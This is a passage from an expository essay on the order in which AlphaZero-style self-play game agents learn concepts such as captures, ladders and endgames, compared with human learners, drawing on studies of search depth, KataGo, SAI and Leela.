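The capture ends with 713 of the 800 visits, a search probability of 0.89. Training then moves the policy's probability for the capture from 0.01 towards 0.89. Once that probability reaches, say, 0.3, later searches try the capture almost immediately and can use their simulations to examine the moves that follow it.

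The second step works only because the network's evaluation already accounts for the value of a rook. Otherwise, the search would gain no information from trying the capture unless it reached the end of the game. AlphaZero's evaluation came to depend on material very early in training, so captures are a likely first tactic for its search to find.

A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, is harder for the search to find. Suppose a knight gives check and also attacks a rook. Black has three ways out of check, and White then has 30 moves, one of which takes the rook. If the policy rates all moves equally, the check gets about 27 of the 800 simulations. After each of Black's replies, only seven or eight simulations are left for White's 30 moves, so the search can easily miss the capture. If the policy has learned to take undefended pieces, the search will try the capture first.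 Each tactic the network learns can therefore help the search find slightly longer ones.

### Why a 50-move line is out of reach

A Go player might have 250 legal moves, so there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of 50 moves. Monte Carlo tree search examines only a fraction of them, and when the policy and the values give it no guidance, it spreads its simulations evenly. With 1,600 simulations, each first move gets about six visits, enough to try five of the opponent's 250 replies once each.

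Now suppose the policy gives the right move a probability q at every step of a forced line. If the values still give no guidance, about 1,600 × qᵈ simulations follow the line for d moves. The search therefore reaches a depth of roughly

d = ln(1,600) / ln(1/q)

| Probability of the right move at each step | Depth with 1,600 simulations | Depth with 6,400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/250 | 1 | 1 |
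| 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 83 |

The search can follow a 50-move line to its end only if q is about 0.86 or higher. A trained policy could plausibly reach that value in a ladder, where both players have few sensible alternatives. A better policy matters much more than a bigger search, because at q = 0.5, four times as many simulations extend the line by only two moves. This fits ELF OpenGo's results, in which the same increase reduced ladder mistakes without eliminating them.

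Real searches can go deeper than this if the positions along the way look promising, or stop sooner if they look bad. A ladder can mislead the search in either direction, because its intermediate positions look much the same whether or not a distant stone will save the group.

The policy learns from the search to favour the forced replies, but the search reaches the end of a long ladder only if the policy already favours them. The agent can start with short ladders near the edge, which the search can finish even with a mediocre policy. If agents learn ladders this way, they should master short ones first and then progressively longer ones. Researchers could check this by sorting ladder tests by length.

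### Search and network in Hex

The best evidence that search finds concepts before the network does comes from Hex. Lovering and colleagues studied an agent with an eight-layer network that played on a nine-by-nine board with 64 simulations per move. At each checkpoint, they recorded whether the agent passed their concept tests with search and with the policy alone. They also trained probes for each concept on about 2,000 boards and tested them on 500 more.

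The agent began to improve on the tests about halfway through training. The search improved before the policy, and the test results improved before the probe results, although the test and probe results levelled off at similar times near the end. The researchers conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network picks them up as it learns to match the search.

The network also learned the layout of the board surprisingly late. Lovering and colleagues compared the first layer's representations of the cells to see whether neighbouring cells had similar ones. This similarity began to increase only after the agent had started to do better on the tests. A search can work without this knowledge because it applies the rules of the game, which already specify which cells touch and who has won.

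But the search relied partly on the network that guided it to find the concepts. It used the same procedure and number of simulations at every checkpoint, so any improvement between checkpoints must have come from the network. The right move also began to stand out from the alternatives well before the agent chose it reliably, which for the bridge happened about 60% of the way through training. A partly trained network could therefore find the move with the help of search before it could do so alone.

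The tests also favoured search, since each position was close to a win or a loss. Lovering and colleagues chose such positions because, when the agent had several ways to win, it often took a slower one and seemed to fail. But the results can't show whether search also comes first for long-term plans. The researchers also didn't change the search during training to see whether the network then learned the concepts at a different time.

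### How much the network absorbs

In the final tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero's raw network was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with five seconds of search per move. At that gap, the raw network would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Yet its rating of 3,055 was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, using search. The network had therefore learned a great deal from its own searches. It could never fully catch up with the searching version, because a better network also makes the search stronger. These ratings measure overall strength at the end of training, so they don't show when the network learned any particular tactic.

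A chess network can also learn to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network that had learned from an earlier version's searches. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solved without search and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, a reply by the opponent and a follow-up. They tested whether the network represented the follow-up while choosing the first move.

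The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured the effect on the first move. Replacing the numbers for the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding those involved in the two moves or the alteration, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple probe of the network also predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

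In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network represents some moves further ahead, up to the player's fourth move, or the seventh counting both sides. This seemed to be near its limit, and the effect depended heavily on the type of position. The network also considered alternative lines, and when Cruz disrupted one, it often switched to the other. The network does look ahead, but not nearly far enough to read a 50-move ladder. Both studies examined a fully trained network, so they don't show when it acquired the ability.

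A network can also work out the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the last layers favoured safer, quieter moves. When the researchers made the network care less about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Ordinary search corrected even more of them:

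| Positions searched | Puzzles in which Leela played the right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 (the policy's choice) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that produces Leela's training targets. Its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of the puzzles, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. They think the positions probably never came up in training. The network therefore seems to apply a tactic reliably only in positions like those in its training games. In other positions it can keep a weakness for a long time, because the search corrects its mistakes during play.

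In one puzzle, early layers favored greedy captures, the ninth favored a check, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. All the layers belong to one finished network, so this sequence shows how that network processes a position. It doesn't show which preference the network learned first, even though it resembles a beginner's progress.

### How people learn to look ahead

People also look further ahead as they improve. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play four-in-a-row against computer opponents over five sessions. They fitted a model to each person's moves that scores positions by their features, searches possible continuations and sometimes overlooks a feature. They defined planning depth as the length of the model's best line, counting both players' moves.

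Over the five sessions, the players came to plan about one move deeper and gained 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' judgement of the features didn't improve, perhaps because they already understood this simple game well. A group of 1,000 users of a mobile version began with poorer judgement, and they improved in planning depth, oversights and judgement.

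In another experiment, people planned more deeply when they had 20 seconds per move instead of five, but they played no better. They may also have overlooked more features, according to the model.

Psychologists have long debated whether expertise comes mostly from look-ahead or from recognising patterns, a question Gobet and Waters (2023) take up in *Searching for answers*. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes an influential account in which experts remember typical arrangements of pieces together with the moves that suit them. AlphaZero's policy has a similar role because it produces candidate moves from the position alone. Pattern recognition and look-ahead are compatible explanations of expertise. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players were better at reconstructing the features used in the researchers' model,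 and suggest that recognising features faster leaves more time to plan. Knowledge may therefore make deeper look-ahead possible in both people and AlphaZero.

Humans and self-play agents are less alike at the start. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people played unfamiliar board games once each. A model that looked one move ahead predicted their moves better than one that looked about five moves ahead, and was the best of three models in about 90% of the games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games with unusual rules.

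Like a human beginner, an untrained AlphaZero looks only a move or two ahead. But in Collins and colleagues' model, beginners know from the rules what counts as progress, such as extending their own line or blocking the opponent's. The untrained agent's value output is arbitrary. Looking one move ahead can therefore help a person in their first game, while the agent must first learn which positions are good.

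The two human studies differ on how far inexperienced players look ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated a depth of about five moves even in the first session, but acknowledge that earlier studies and the players' own accounts suggest less. Their estimate fell when they let the model stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change. The finding that depth increases with practice is more reliable than the exact depth.

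### Whether search makes play more human

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues found that adding search to Maia, a program that imitates human chess players, made its predictions of their moves less accurate, although search should help if people look ahead. Just ten simulations per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running more made no difference.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got a different result by controlling how far the search could depart from the human-trained policy. Monte Carlo tree search approximately maximises

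Σ Q(a)π(a) − λ × KL(policy ‖ π)

The first term is the average value of the moves (a) that the search chooses, and KL measures how far the search probabilities π are from the original policy. A higher c_puct raises λ, which keeps the search closer to the policy. The researchers ran 50 simulations per move with the original Maia networks and with a Go network trained on professional games. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each predicted.

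| Network | No search | c_puct = 5 | c_puct = 2 | c_puct = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Search improves predictions when it stays close to the policy and makes them worse when it departs too far. This probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies, but perhaps not all of it, since even the loosest setting in the table lowered Maia 1900's accuracy by less than a point.

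Search improved predictions most for stronger players. The best setting added 1.1 points for players rated 1900 and 0.2 for those rated 1100. The gain was larger still when a network predicted players rated above its training level. Jacob and colleagues suggest that as people improve, their play changes in a way that resembles adding this kind of search. That would be a similarity between human and machine learning, but the data compare different players rather than follow the same ones over time. The search also started from a policy that already imitated people. An early self-play checkpoint has no such policy, so search could just as well make it stronger in ways no human would choose.

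### What search explains about the order

Search is a good explanation for why an AlphaZero-type agent would learn a two-move capture before a 50-move ladder, and why people might learn them in a different order. The length of a line limits the agent's search, but a person who understands two steps of a ladder can repeat them across the whole board.

The explanation works less well for knowledge that doesn't depend on forced moves. Search can't reveal that material matters until the value output has learned this from game results, and it doesn't determine whether the agent learns about king safety or mobility next. Tesauro's backgammon networks also showed that a preference for tactics can develop without search.

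Training the same agent with different numbers of simulations would measure the effect of search, but modest changes might reveal little. With a poor policy, even four times as many simulations barely deepen the search, so the agent could be late to handle ladders in every run. A stronger test would give the agent a separate program that follows forced captures to the end and adds the results to its search. If the agent then handled ladders early, while king safety and mobility kept their places in the learning order, limited search depth would be the likely reason that ladders normally come late.

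## Learning from equal copies and learning from teachers

Search helps only with positions that come up, and in self-play the agent's own skill largely determines which ones do. Its opponent has the same gaps in knowledge. A human beginner can play stronger opponents, hear rules explained in words, and solve problems a teacher has chosen to illustrate one idea. These differences could change the order of learning even if both learners had the same abilities.

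### Errors that neither side punishes

AlphaZero learns that a move is bad when it loses games after playing it, or when its search finds a strong reply. If the opponent rarely plays that reply, the game results contain very little information about the mistake. Suppose two players are evenly matched and never draw, and a mistake lowers a player's expected result from 0 to −0.8 if the opponent punishes it. If the opponent punishes it half the time, the average falls to −0.4, which would stand out from chance after about 20 games. If the opponent punishes it 2% of the time, the average falls to only −0.016, which would take more than 15,000 games to detect.

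The search may not make up for this, because it uses the same network to choose moves for both sides and can overlook the same reply.

In Uberdude's 2018 forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck*, the Go player Bill Spight blamed this "mutual blindness" for Leela Zero's trouble with ladders, since neither copy would play out a ladder it couldn't read. Another player, moha, objected that the losing side has a reason to gamble on an unclear ladder, so self-play should sometimes produce games where one is played out. A third, kwhyte, expected the network to first learn to assume that all unclear ladders work, because running away in a ladder that works is a much worse mistake than chasing in one that fails. This would fit the recollection that Leela Zero tended to play as if ladders worked.

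Spight added that the problem has nothing to do with AI and that humans have it too. Two beginners who only played each other could share a blind spot for years, but most people who take up Go soon meet someone who doesn't share their blind spots.

An equal opponent also has advantages. Plaat describes self-play as a natural progression from easy to hard, since the opponent improves along with the agent. A beginner who played only champions would lose whatever they did, so they would learn little from the results about which moves were better. Equal opponents therefore help a player learn to avoid mistakes that both sides sometimes punish, though they are bad at revealing mistakes that neither side ever punishes.

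KataGo's training includes a partial remedy. Wu had the program branch from 2.5% of positions to try an alternative move, usually drawn from the policy but occasionally chosen at random. A full search then looked for the best reply, and the network trained on the result. This gave the network some practice at refuting moves that a full search might never play. Wu thought these and similar variations probably had little effect on KataGo's overall strength, and used them mainly to make it better at analysing amateur games. The variations also help only when the search can find the refutation, so they wouldn't be enough to teach the network a long ladder.

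### What teachers add and what people already know

A Go teacher can explain ladder breakers in one sentence, without waiting for a ladder to come up in a game, then set several problems that are identical except for the position of one distant stone. The pupil can see that only this stone changes the answer. Across self-play games, the rest of the board varies too, and each result also depends on hundreds of other moves.

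People can also learn quickly without a teacher, partly because they know so much before their first game. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this with simple video games of coloured squares moving around a grid. The 32 human players had to work out what each colour did and how to win. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level, and the group solved 75% of the levels they attempted.

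The researchers compared people with several kinds of AI agent by counting the steps each took to win a level for the first time. The table shows how far each agent's distribution of steps was from the human one on a logarithmic scale, where 0 would mean identical distributions.

| Agent | Relevant knowledge before the first game | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and searches ahead | None | 3.22 |
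| DDQN, which learns the value of each action | None | 3.07 |
| EMPA, which tests hypotheses about the rules | The kinds of rules such games can have | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, a language model that reasons in steps | Its training text, plus general hints about grid games | 0.28 |

The two agents that started without relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude more experience than people. Knowing what kinds of rules to expect probably explains much of the human advantage, although EMPA and the language model also reason differently from the other two agents. None of the agents learned by self-play, and the comparison measured learning speed, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned concepts.

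Prior knowledge could still affect the order. A person who already expects walls to block movement doesn't have to learn this from the game, so the first thing an agent discovers may be missing from the human sequence. The effect should be smaller in chess and Go, where AlphaZero's search has the rules from the start. In those games, Collins and colleagues' model suggests that people have an advantage because they can tell from the rules what counts as progress.

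People's prior ideas can also mislead them. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* tracked people as they repeatedly played four-in-a-row, Othello on a six-by-six board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Each game has a tempting but short-sighted way to play. In Othello, for example, a novice may choose the move that flips the most discs, even if it leaves few good moves for later. With experience, people shifted fairly steadily from such moves to ones that were better in the long run.

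This resembles AlphaGo Zero's early focus on capturing stones, and it suggests that people can go through a greedy stage just by playing, without a course that teaches greedy ideas first. A sequence of two stages is weak evidence of a shared order, but not every learner followed it. The study also tested language-model agents designed to learn from their own experience, and their improvements were often noisy and short-lived.

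### Common positions and rare ones

A teacher can show a rare position as often as necessary. In self-play, an agent sees some positions constantly and most of them hardly ever. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured this imbalance with small AlphaZero agents for Connect Four, checkers, Pentago (a line-making game with rotating quarters of the board) and Oware (a game of moving and capturing seeds). They ranked positions from most to least common in the agents' games and found that frequency roughly followed a power law:

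S(n) ∝ 1 / n^α

S(n) is the frequency of the position at rank n, and α determines how quickly frequency falls as n increases. If α is 1, the hundredth most common position comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one. The measured α values for the four games were between 0.75 and 1.05.

Most of this pattern arises because games branch. Imagine a game in which players choose at random between two moves each turn and can't reach the same position by different routes. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the two positions after it in half the games, and each of the next four in a quarter. Frequency therefore falls in steps, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Real rules and skilled play smooth out the steps. The popularity of human chess and Go openings also follows a power law, so people who learn only by playing face a similar imbalance.

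Neumann and Gros wanted to know whether agents learn common positions first. They took the idea from a model of language-model training that Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. The model divides knowledge into separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law, and assumes that a network learns the most frequent task first, then the next, and so on. If learning a task always reduces the error on it by the same amount, the avoidable error that remains after n tasks is proportional to

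n^(1−α)

With α = 1.5, learning four times as many tasks halves the remaining error. The formula requires α to be above 1, but the values for board positions are mostly below 1, so results from games test the predicted order better than they test the formula.

In Connect Four, the researchers compared the value output of networks of different sizes with the true result of each position, calculated with a solver. The networks were most accurate on the most common positions, and their error tended to rise as positions became rarer. This is surprising because common positions come early in the game, when most of the play is still ahead, and the solver took far longer to work them out. If difficulty for a solver determined what networks learn best, they would be more accurate on the rarer positions.

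But a network may easily memorise a position that is hard to calculate. If the same opening position appears in thousands of training games, the network can learn its average result without learning why one side wins. It has to estimate the result of a rare position from similar ones. The error also rises smoothly, whereas the model predicts a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned tasks. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because board positions aren't independent tasks.

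Most of this evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes, so it reveals little about the order in which any one network learned. A small network at the end of training may be quite unlike a large one halfway through. But the researchers also followed their largest Oware agent through training. Oware boards empty as players capture seeds, so some endings recur often enough to be among the most common positions. The agent's error on late positions fell steadily, while its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose again. The agent had apparently forgotten some of what it had learned about the opening, which a single date for when it learned openings would not show.

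The frequency of a position is also different from the frequency of a concept. Two long ladders almost never occur in exactly the same position, but they test the same skill. To find out whether frequency explains why agents learn ladders late, researchers would need to count how often each concept, including ladders, affects the result of training games, and compare the counts with the order in which the agent learned the concepts.

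How often a network sees each position can affect what it learns. Neumann and Gros cite a 2024 experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on annotated human chess games. The networks did better on puzzles when every distinct position was equally likely to appear in training than when common positions appeared more often. This supports the idea that training on a teacher's selection of positions can work better than training on positions as often as they naturally occur, although the experiment didn't use self-play and puzzle accuracy doesn't show the order of learning.

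### Whether endgames come before openings

*ELF OpenGo* gave a reason to expect agents to learn openings late. A search with an untrained network has reliable information only in the last few moves, where it can reach the end of the game and count the score. Once the network has learned those moves, it can guide the search slightly earlier in the game, and knowledge should spread backwards until it reaches the opening. If frequency determined the order instead, agents should learn openings early, because every game begins from the same position.

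Tian and colleagues tested this by dividing games into moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180. For each stage, they tracked how often the network chose the same move as professional players and as an earlier version of the program that had already beaten professionals. Agreement improved at nearly the same rate on the two later stages, and only slightly faster than on the first 60 moves. They traced the slower improvement on the opening to a period near the start of training when the network fitted its early games too closely.

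This is weak evidence for a backward order. One likely reason is that the final result is the value target for every position, so the agent gets some very noisy information about the opening from the first game onwards. The test may also have missed part of the effect, because Go games often last well over 200 moves and moves 121–180 can still be in the middlegame.

A teacher can impose a backward order even if it doesn't arise strongly on its own. In *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum*, West, Maire and colleagues (2019) observe that people usually learn how a game ends among the first things they learn about it. They trained AlphaZero-type agents on Reversi and on a simplified Racing Kings, a chess variant in which players race their kings across the board. In Racing Kings, the agent first learned from only the last tenth of each game, then from the last third, and after several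 more steps from the whole game. It played at random until it reached the part it was learning from.

The curriculum agents won more often early in training than agents that learned from whole games throughout, but the ordinary agents caught up in every experiment once the curriculum covered whole games. Part of the early lead came from the time saved by playing the early moves at random. The curriculum agents were also ahead after the same number of training steps, and West and colleagues argue that an untrained network's opening moves provide almost no useful examples. The experiments measured only wins, so they don't show whether the agents learned any concepts in a different order.

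### Puzzles and chosen starting positions

Researchers can also start self-play games from puzzles. The agent then practises positions that it would almost never reach by itself, but it still has to find the solutions. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) did this in chess with two sets of puzzles that are difficult for computers. The Penrose set includes fortresses, which are positions where one side has much less material but the other can't break through. The table shows the share of puzzles that AlphaZero solved with a million simulations per position.

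| Starting positions in training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| The puzzles used in the test | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Other puzzles from the same set | Not tested | 88.24% |
| A different Penrose position from the one tested | Not tested | 11.76% |

Practice from the right positions filled most of the large gaps that normal self-play had left and a deep search couldn't fill. The agent's success on other puzzles from the same set shows that it hadn't just memorised answers. However, what it learned from one Penrose position helped little in another. Zahavy and colleagues note that humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, despite being weaker players overall.

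The experiment changed what AlphaZero had learned by the end of training, but the design can't show whether it learned about fortresses before or after king safety, or whether the extra practice delayed any other learning.

KataGo's developers have similarly used chosen positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes training the program from positions in a very difficult Go problem, including past human attempts to solve it, without labeling the moves people thought best. The developers made each move number about equally likely as a starting point. The number of variations multiplies with every move, so choosing evenly among all positions would have produced almost only late ones.

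KataGo also trained on hand-made positions to correct a weakness in how it played the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that another network, trained without those positions, seems to have had the same weakness. Self-play alone had apparently not removed it, and people had to notice it before they could add positions to correct it.

An agent can also choose its own problems. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) started about half of an agent's training games from positions it had badly misjudged. They measured the misjudgement, or regret, as the squared difference between the search's value and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. If the value stays at 0.6, the regret is 0.16 if the player wins and 2.56 if the player loses.

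Agents trained with the method averaged 77 Elo points higher than AlphaZero in small-board Go, Othello and Hex. In one Go position, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first in the disputed area loses their stones. The agent's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training, and its win rate from another position with the same pattern rose to 85%.

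Tsai and colleagues also recorded which stage of the game the restarts came from. Early in training on the nine-by-nine Go board, the agent favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, and later it favoured positions closer to the opening. Othello and Hex showed a similar shift. This looks like the backward order expected in *ELF OpenGo*, at least from the middlegame to the opening. But a version that chose positions only by their measured regret, without a network trained to rank them, showed no clear preference for any stage in Go. The shift may therefore depend on how the agent selected its positions.

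Regret also can't reliably expose an error that neither side notices. If White makes a mistake while expecting to win, and Black doesn't see the refutation, White may go on to win as expected. The regret is then small and doesn't prompt the agent to return to the position. A human teacher who knows the refutation would stop the game at the mistake.

Human data can also make a self-play agent judge positions more like people do, as in Topping's experiment with four-in-a-row. But the experiment did not show whether the agents learned the features of the board in a more human order.

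## Winning as the only goal and human intermediate goals

A Go teacher may first tell beginners to capture stones and, a few lessons later, to surround territory. AlphaZero is trained only to win, and a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by 50. If people and agents pursue different goals, they could learn different things first, or play in ways that hide what they have learned.

### A safe half-point or a risky 20

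At the end of a game of Go, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, because Black moves first.

| | Safe move | Large move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 90% |
| Margin if Black wins | 0.5 points | 20 points |
| Margin if Black loses | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss | 0.98 | 0.80 |
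| Average score difference | +0.4 points | +17 points |

When a safe move loses one game in 100 and a larger move scores more but loses one in ten, an agent that maximises its chance of winning plays the safe move, while one that maximises its score plays the larger move.

To an observer, the safe move can look like a beginner's slack move, which gives away points for nothing. A beginner might play the same move to defend stones that were never in danger. The large move wins nine times out of ten, so the observer will usually find that it would have worked. The benefit of the safe move only becomes clear over many games.

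Some of an agent's moves really are slack, though, and make it no safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace them to the shape of the winning probability, which they model as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead))

The lead is in points and includes komi, and β measures how certain the lead is. If β is 1, losing a one-point lead lowers a player's chance of winning from 73% to 50%, while dropping from a ten-point lead to a nine-point lead lowers it by less than 0.01 percentage points. An agent that considers only the winning probability can barely distinguish a ten-point lead from a nine-point one. This also helps explain why the Hex agent often took a slower win. Lovering and colleagues show one position in which every available move has a value above 0.99.

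Slack moves can still lose games. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) note that a series of them occasionally loses an advantage. The agent's estimate of the safe move in the table can also be wrong. In the Go forum discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, one player suggested that a larger margin could protect a program against its blind spots.

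Slack moves, like the wasted moves in Hex, can make a skill seem to appear later than it does, because an agent may know how to play an endgame precisely but do so only in close games.

### Why agents that play only to win start out greedy

OpenAI Five earned reward for collecting gold, but nothing in AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded captures, and it still went through a greedy phase.

The likely reason is that captures are a good proxy for winning when both players are weak, as they are early in self-play. Captured stones are worth points straight away, and keeping those points takes little skill. Influence helps only players who can turn it into territory, and an exposed king in chess matters only if the opponent can attack it. A value estimate that fits weak players' games will therefore give a lot of weight to captures and very little to influence or king safety.

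Suppose a chess player can win a pawn by exposing their king. The extra pawn raises their chance of winning from 50% to 55%, unless the opponent finds a winning attack. If the opponent finds it in a share r of games, the player's chance is

0.55 × (1 − r)

Taking the pawn is correct against an opponent who finds the attack 4% of the time, because the player wins 52.8% of games. If the opponent finds it 40% of the time, the player wins only 33%. The capture stops being worthwhile when the opponent finds the attack about 9% of the time.

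If this explanation is right, a greedy habit should fade once the agent's copies can punish it, however many training steps that takes. A proxy should keep its weight if it still predicts the result between strong players. Material in chess is an example, since the network's piece values ended up close to the textbook ones even as king safety became important. But material may decide fewer games once both sides stop giving pieces away, because it will then be nearly equal in most positions.

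Tesauro's explanation, that networks learn simple sums first, also predicts early greed. Training a new network only on games between strong players could help show whether the greed in self-play comes from this simplicity or from the weakness of the early players. If the network still relied almost entirely on material at first, simplicity would be the better explanation. If it took king safety into account from the start, weak play would be the more likely cause.

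### KataGo's extra training targets

KataGo's network has to predict more than the winner. Wu added outputs for the final score difference and for who will own each point of the board at the end. The ownership part of the loss is

−w Σ o log ô

Here o records whether a player ended up owning a point, ô is the network's prediction, and the sum covers both players and every point. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, so predicting ownership of the whole board has a weight of 1.5, the same as predicting the winner.

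Wu added these targets because the result of a game contains very little information about why a player lost. If the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The ownership target produces a large error in that corner and small errors elsewhere, so the network should need fewer games to correct its mistake.

In runs of about two days, KataGo reached a rating of 1,329 with the ownership and score targets and 1,139 without them. It needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength without the targets. The benefit lasted until the end of the runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional, so more detailed feedback helps well beyond the beginner stage.

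These targets change what the network predicts, but they don't reward the program for taking territory. KataGo also gives some credit for a better score when it chooses moves. In an earlier version of his paper, Wu removed only this credit and found that learning slowed down. The search probabilities also became more spread out, which fits the idea that an agent rewarded only for winning gains little by choosing one winning move over another. The policy then has a less precise target to learn from.

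### What happens when SAI plays for a larger margin

SAI, a Go program based on Leela Zero, learns about the score without receiving it as a reward. Morandin and colleagues trained it on wins and losses in games with many different values of komi. Some games started from a position in the middle of another game, with komi reset to make that position even. From these results, the network learned to estimate both the lead and β.

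SAI can then play as if its lead were smaller. It calculates its chance of winning under a range of imaginary handicaps, from none up to one that would make the game even, and averages the results. At the most extreme setting, it always plays as if the game were even, so it treats every point as important.

The table shows results from *SAI* for three strong networks playing White on a nine-by-nine board. The weak opponent was an earlier SAI network that still played better than a strong amateur. The margins are averages over the games the strong networks won.

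| Handicaps that SAI considers | Wins against the weak network | Winning margin against it | Wins against an equal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 7.5 points | 69.2% |
| From none to halfway to an even chance | 96.8% | 12.3 points | 61.8% |
| From none to an even game | 96.5% | 16.6 points | 57.3% |
| Only the one that makes the game even | 80.8% | 31.2 points | 43.8% |

Against the weak network, SAI could more than double its margin with almost no drop in its win rate. Against an equal opponent, playing for points lowered its win rate sharply, and the most extreme setting cut its wins as Black from 30% to 0.5%. Most of this drop disappeared when SAI played for points only after its estimated chance of winning had passed 70%.

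Morandin and colleagues also tested whether playing for points reduces slack moves. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by SAI and 20 by Leela Zero against the same weak network, without being told which program had played. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. But Leela Zero won all 200 of the games its sample came from, while SAI won 194 of its 200.

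SAI used these settings mainly in test games, because high values seemed to harm its training. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) went further in *Leela Zero Score* and trained a network to maximise the score itself. The network learned to play sensibly, but stopped improving about 1,500 Elo points below a comparable SAI network.

Its final network lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, despite having a clear advantage in several. It didn't sacrifice a few stones for a larger gain, and in balanced positions it sometimes attacked recklessly when it could have settled for a narrow win. Both are typical beginner's faults. The agent was trained for points, and it seems to have kept a greedy style that agents trained only to win abandon.

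### Faster learning and the order of learning

Neither Wu nor Morandin and colleagues observed the order in which their programs learned concepts. Wu measured playing strength against computation. Morandin and colleagues tracked strength, preferred first moves and the komi that would make the game fair. Their two training runs both settled on a fair komi of about 7 points, even though the networks preferred different first moves. KataGo's extra targets may have led it to understand territory earlier relative to other concepts, or to learn everything sooner, and a higher rating at the same point in training is consistent with either explanation.

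In the more recent *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) gave AlphaZero an extra target based on a solver's perfect moves. In Connect Four, the share of moves that matched the solver rose from 78.5% to 84.9%, and the first mistake came later in the game. They tested only the final checkpoints, so their results also can't show when the agents learned anything.

Schmidt and colleagues followed agents through training in a small game where each player tries to get a chess king across the board. A game that lasted too long was a draw. Agents that received the same reward for every win took time to unlearn delaying moves that turned winning positions into draws. Agents that received a larger reward for quick wins soon played perfectly. This suggests the reward can affect when an agent learns to finish a game efficiently. But the test combined winning and speed in one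 score, so it doesn't show when agents learned each skill.

### People also want to win

Winning is the goal for both human players and agents. People can't look at a Go board and read off a winning probability, but they can count points, so territory serves as an intermediate goal. Pasqualini and colleagues similarly observe that people estimate the score when they play, whereas these programs estimate their chance of winning.

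Intermediate goals can also help programs that have trouble judging a position. Carcassonne is a board game in which players score points by building a landscape from tiles. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a tree-search program that plays the game. One version uses the score difference as its reward, and the other uses only the result. With 400 simulations, the version that used the score difference won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. With so little search, the score difference was evidently a more useful guide than the result.

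An intermediate goal can distract an agent from winning. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes agents for a strategy video game in which players build armies and attack each other's bases. An agent that learned only from wins and losses did relatively poorly against difficult opponents, but one that learned to raise the game's own score sometimes missed its best opportunity to win because it ignored a chance to attack the enemy base.

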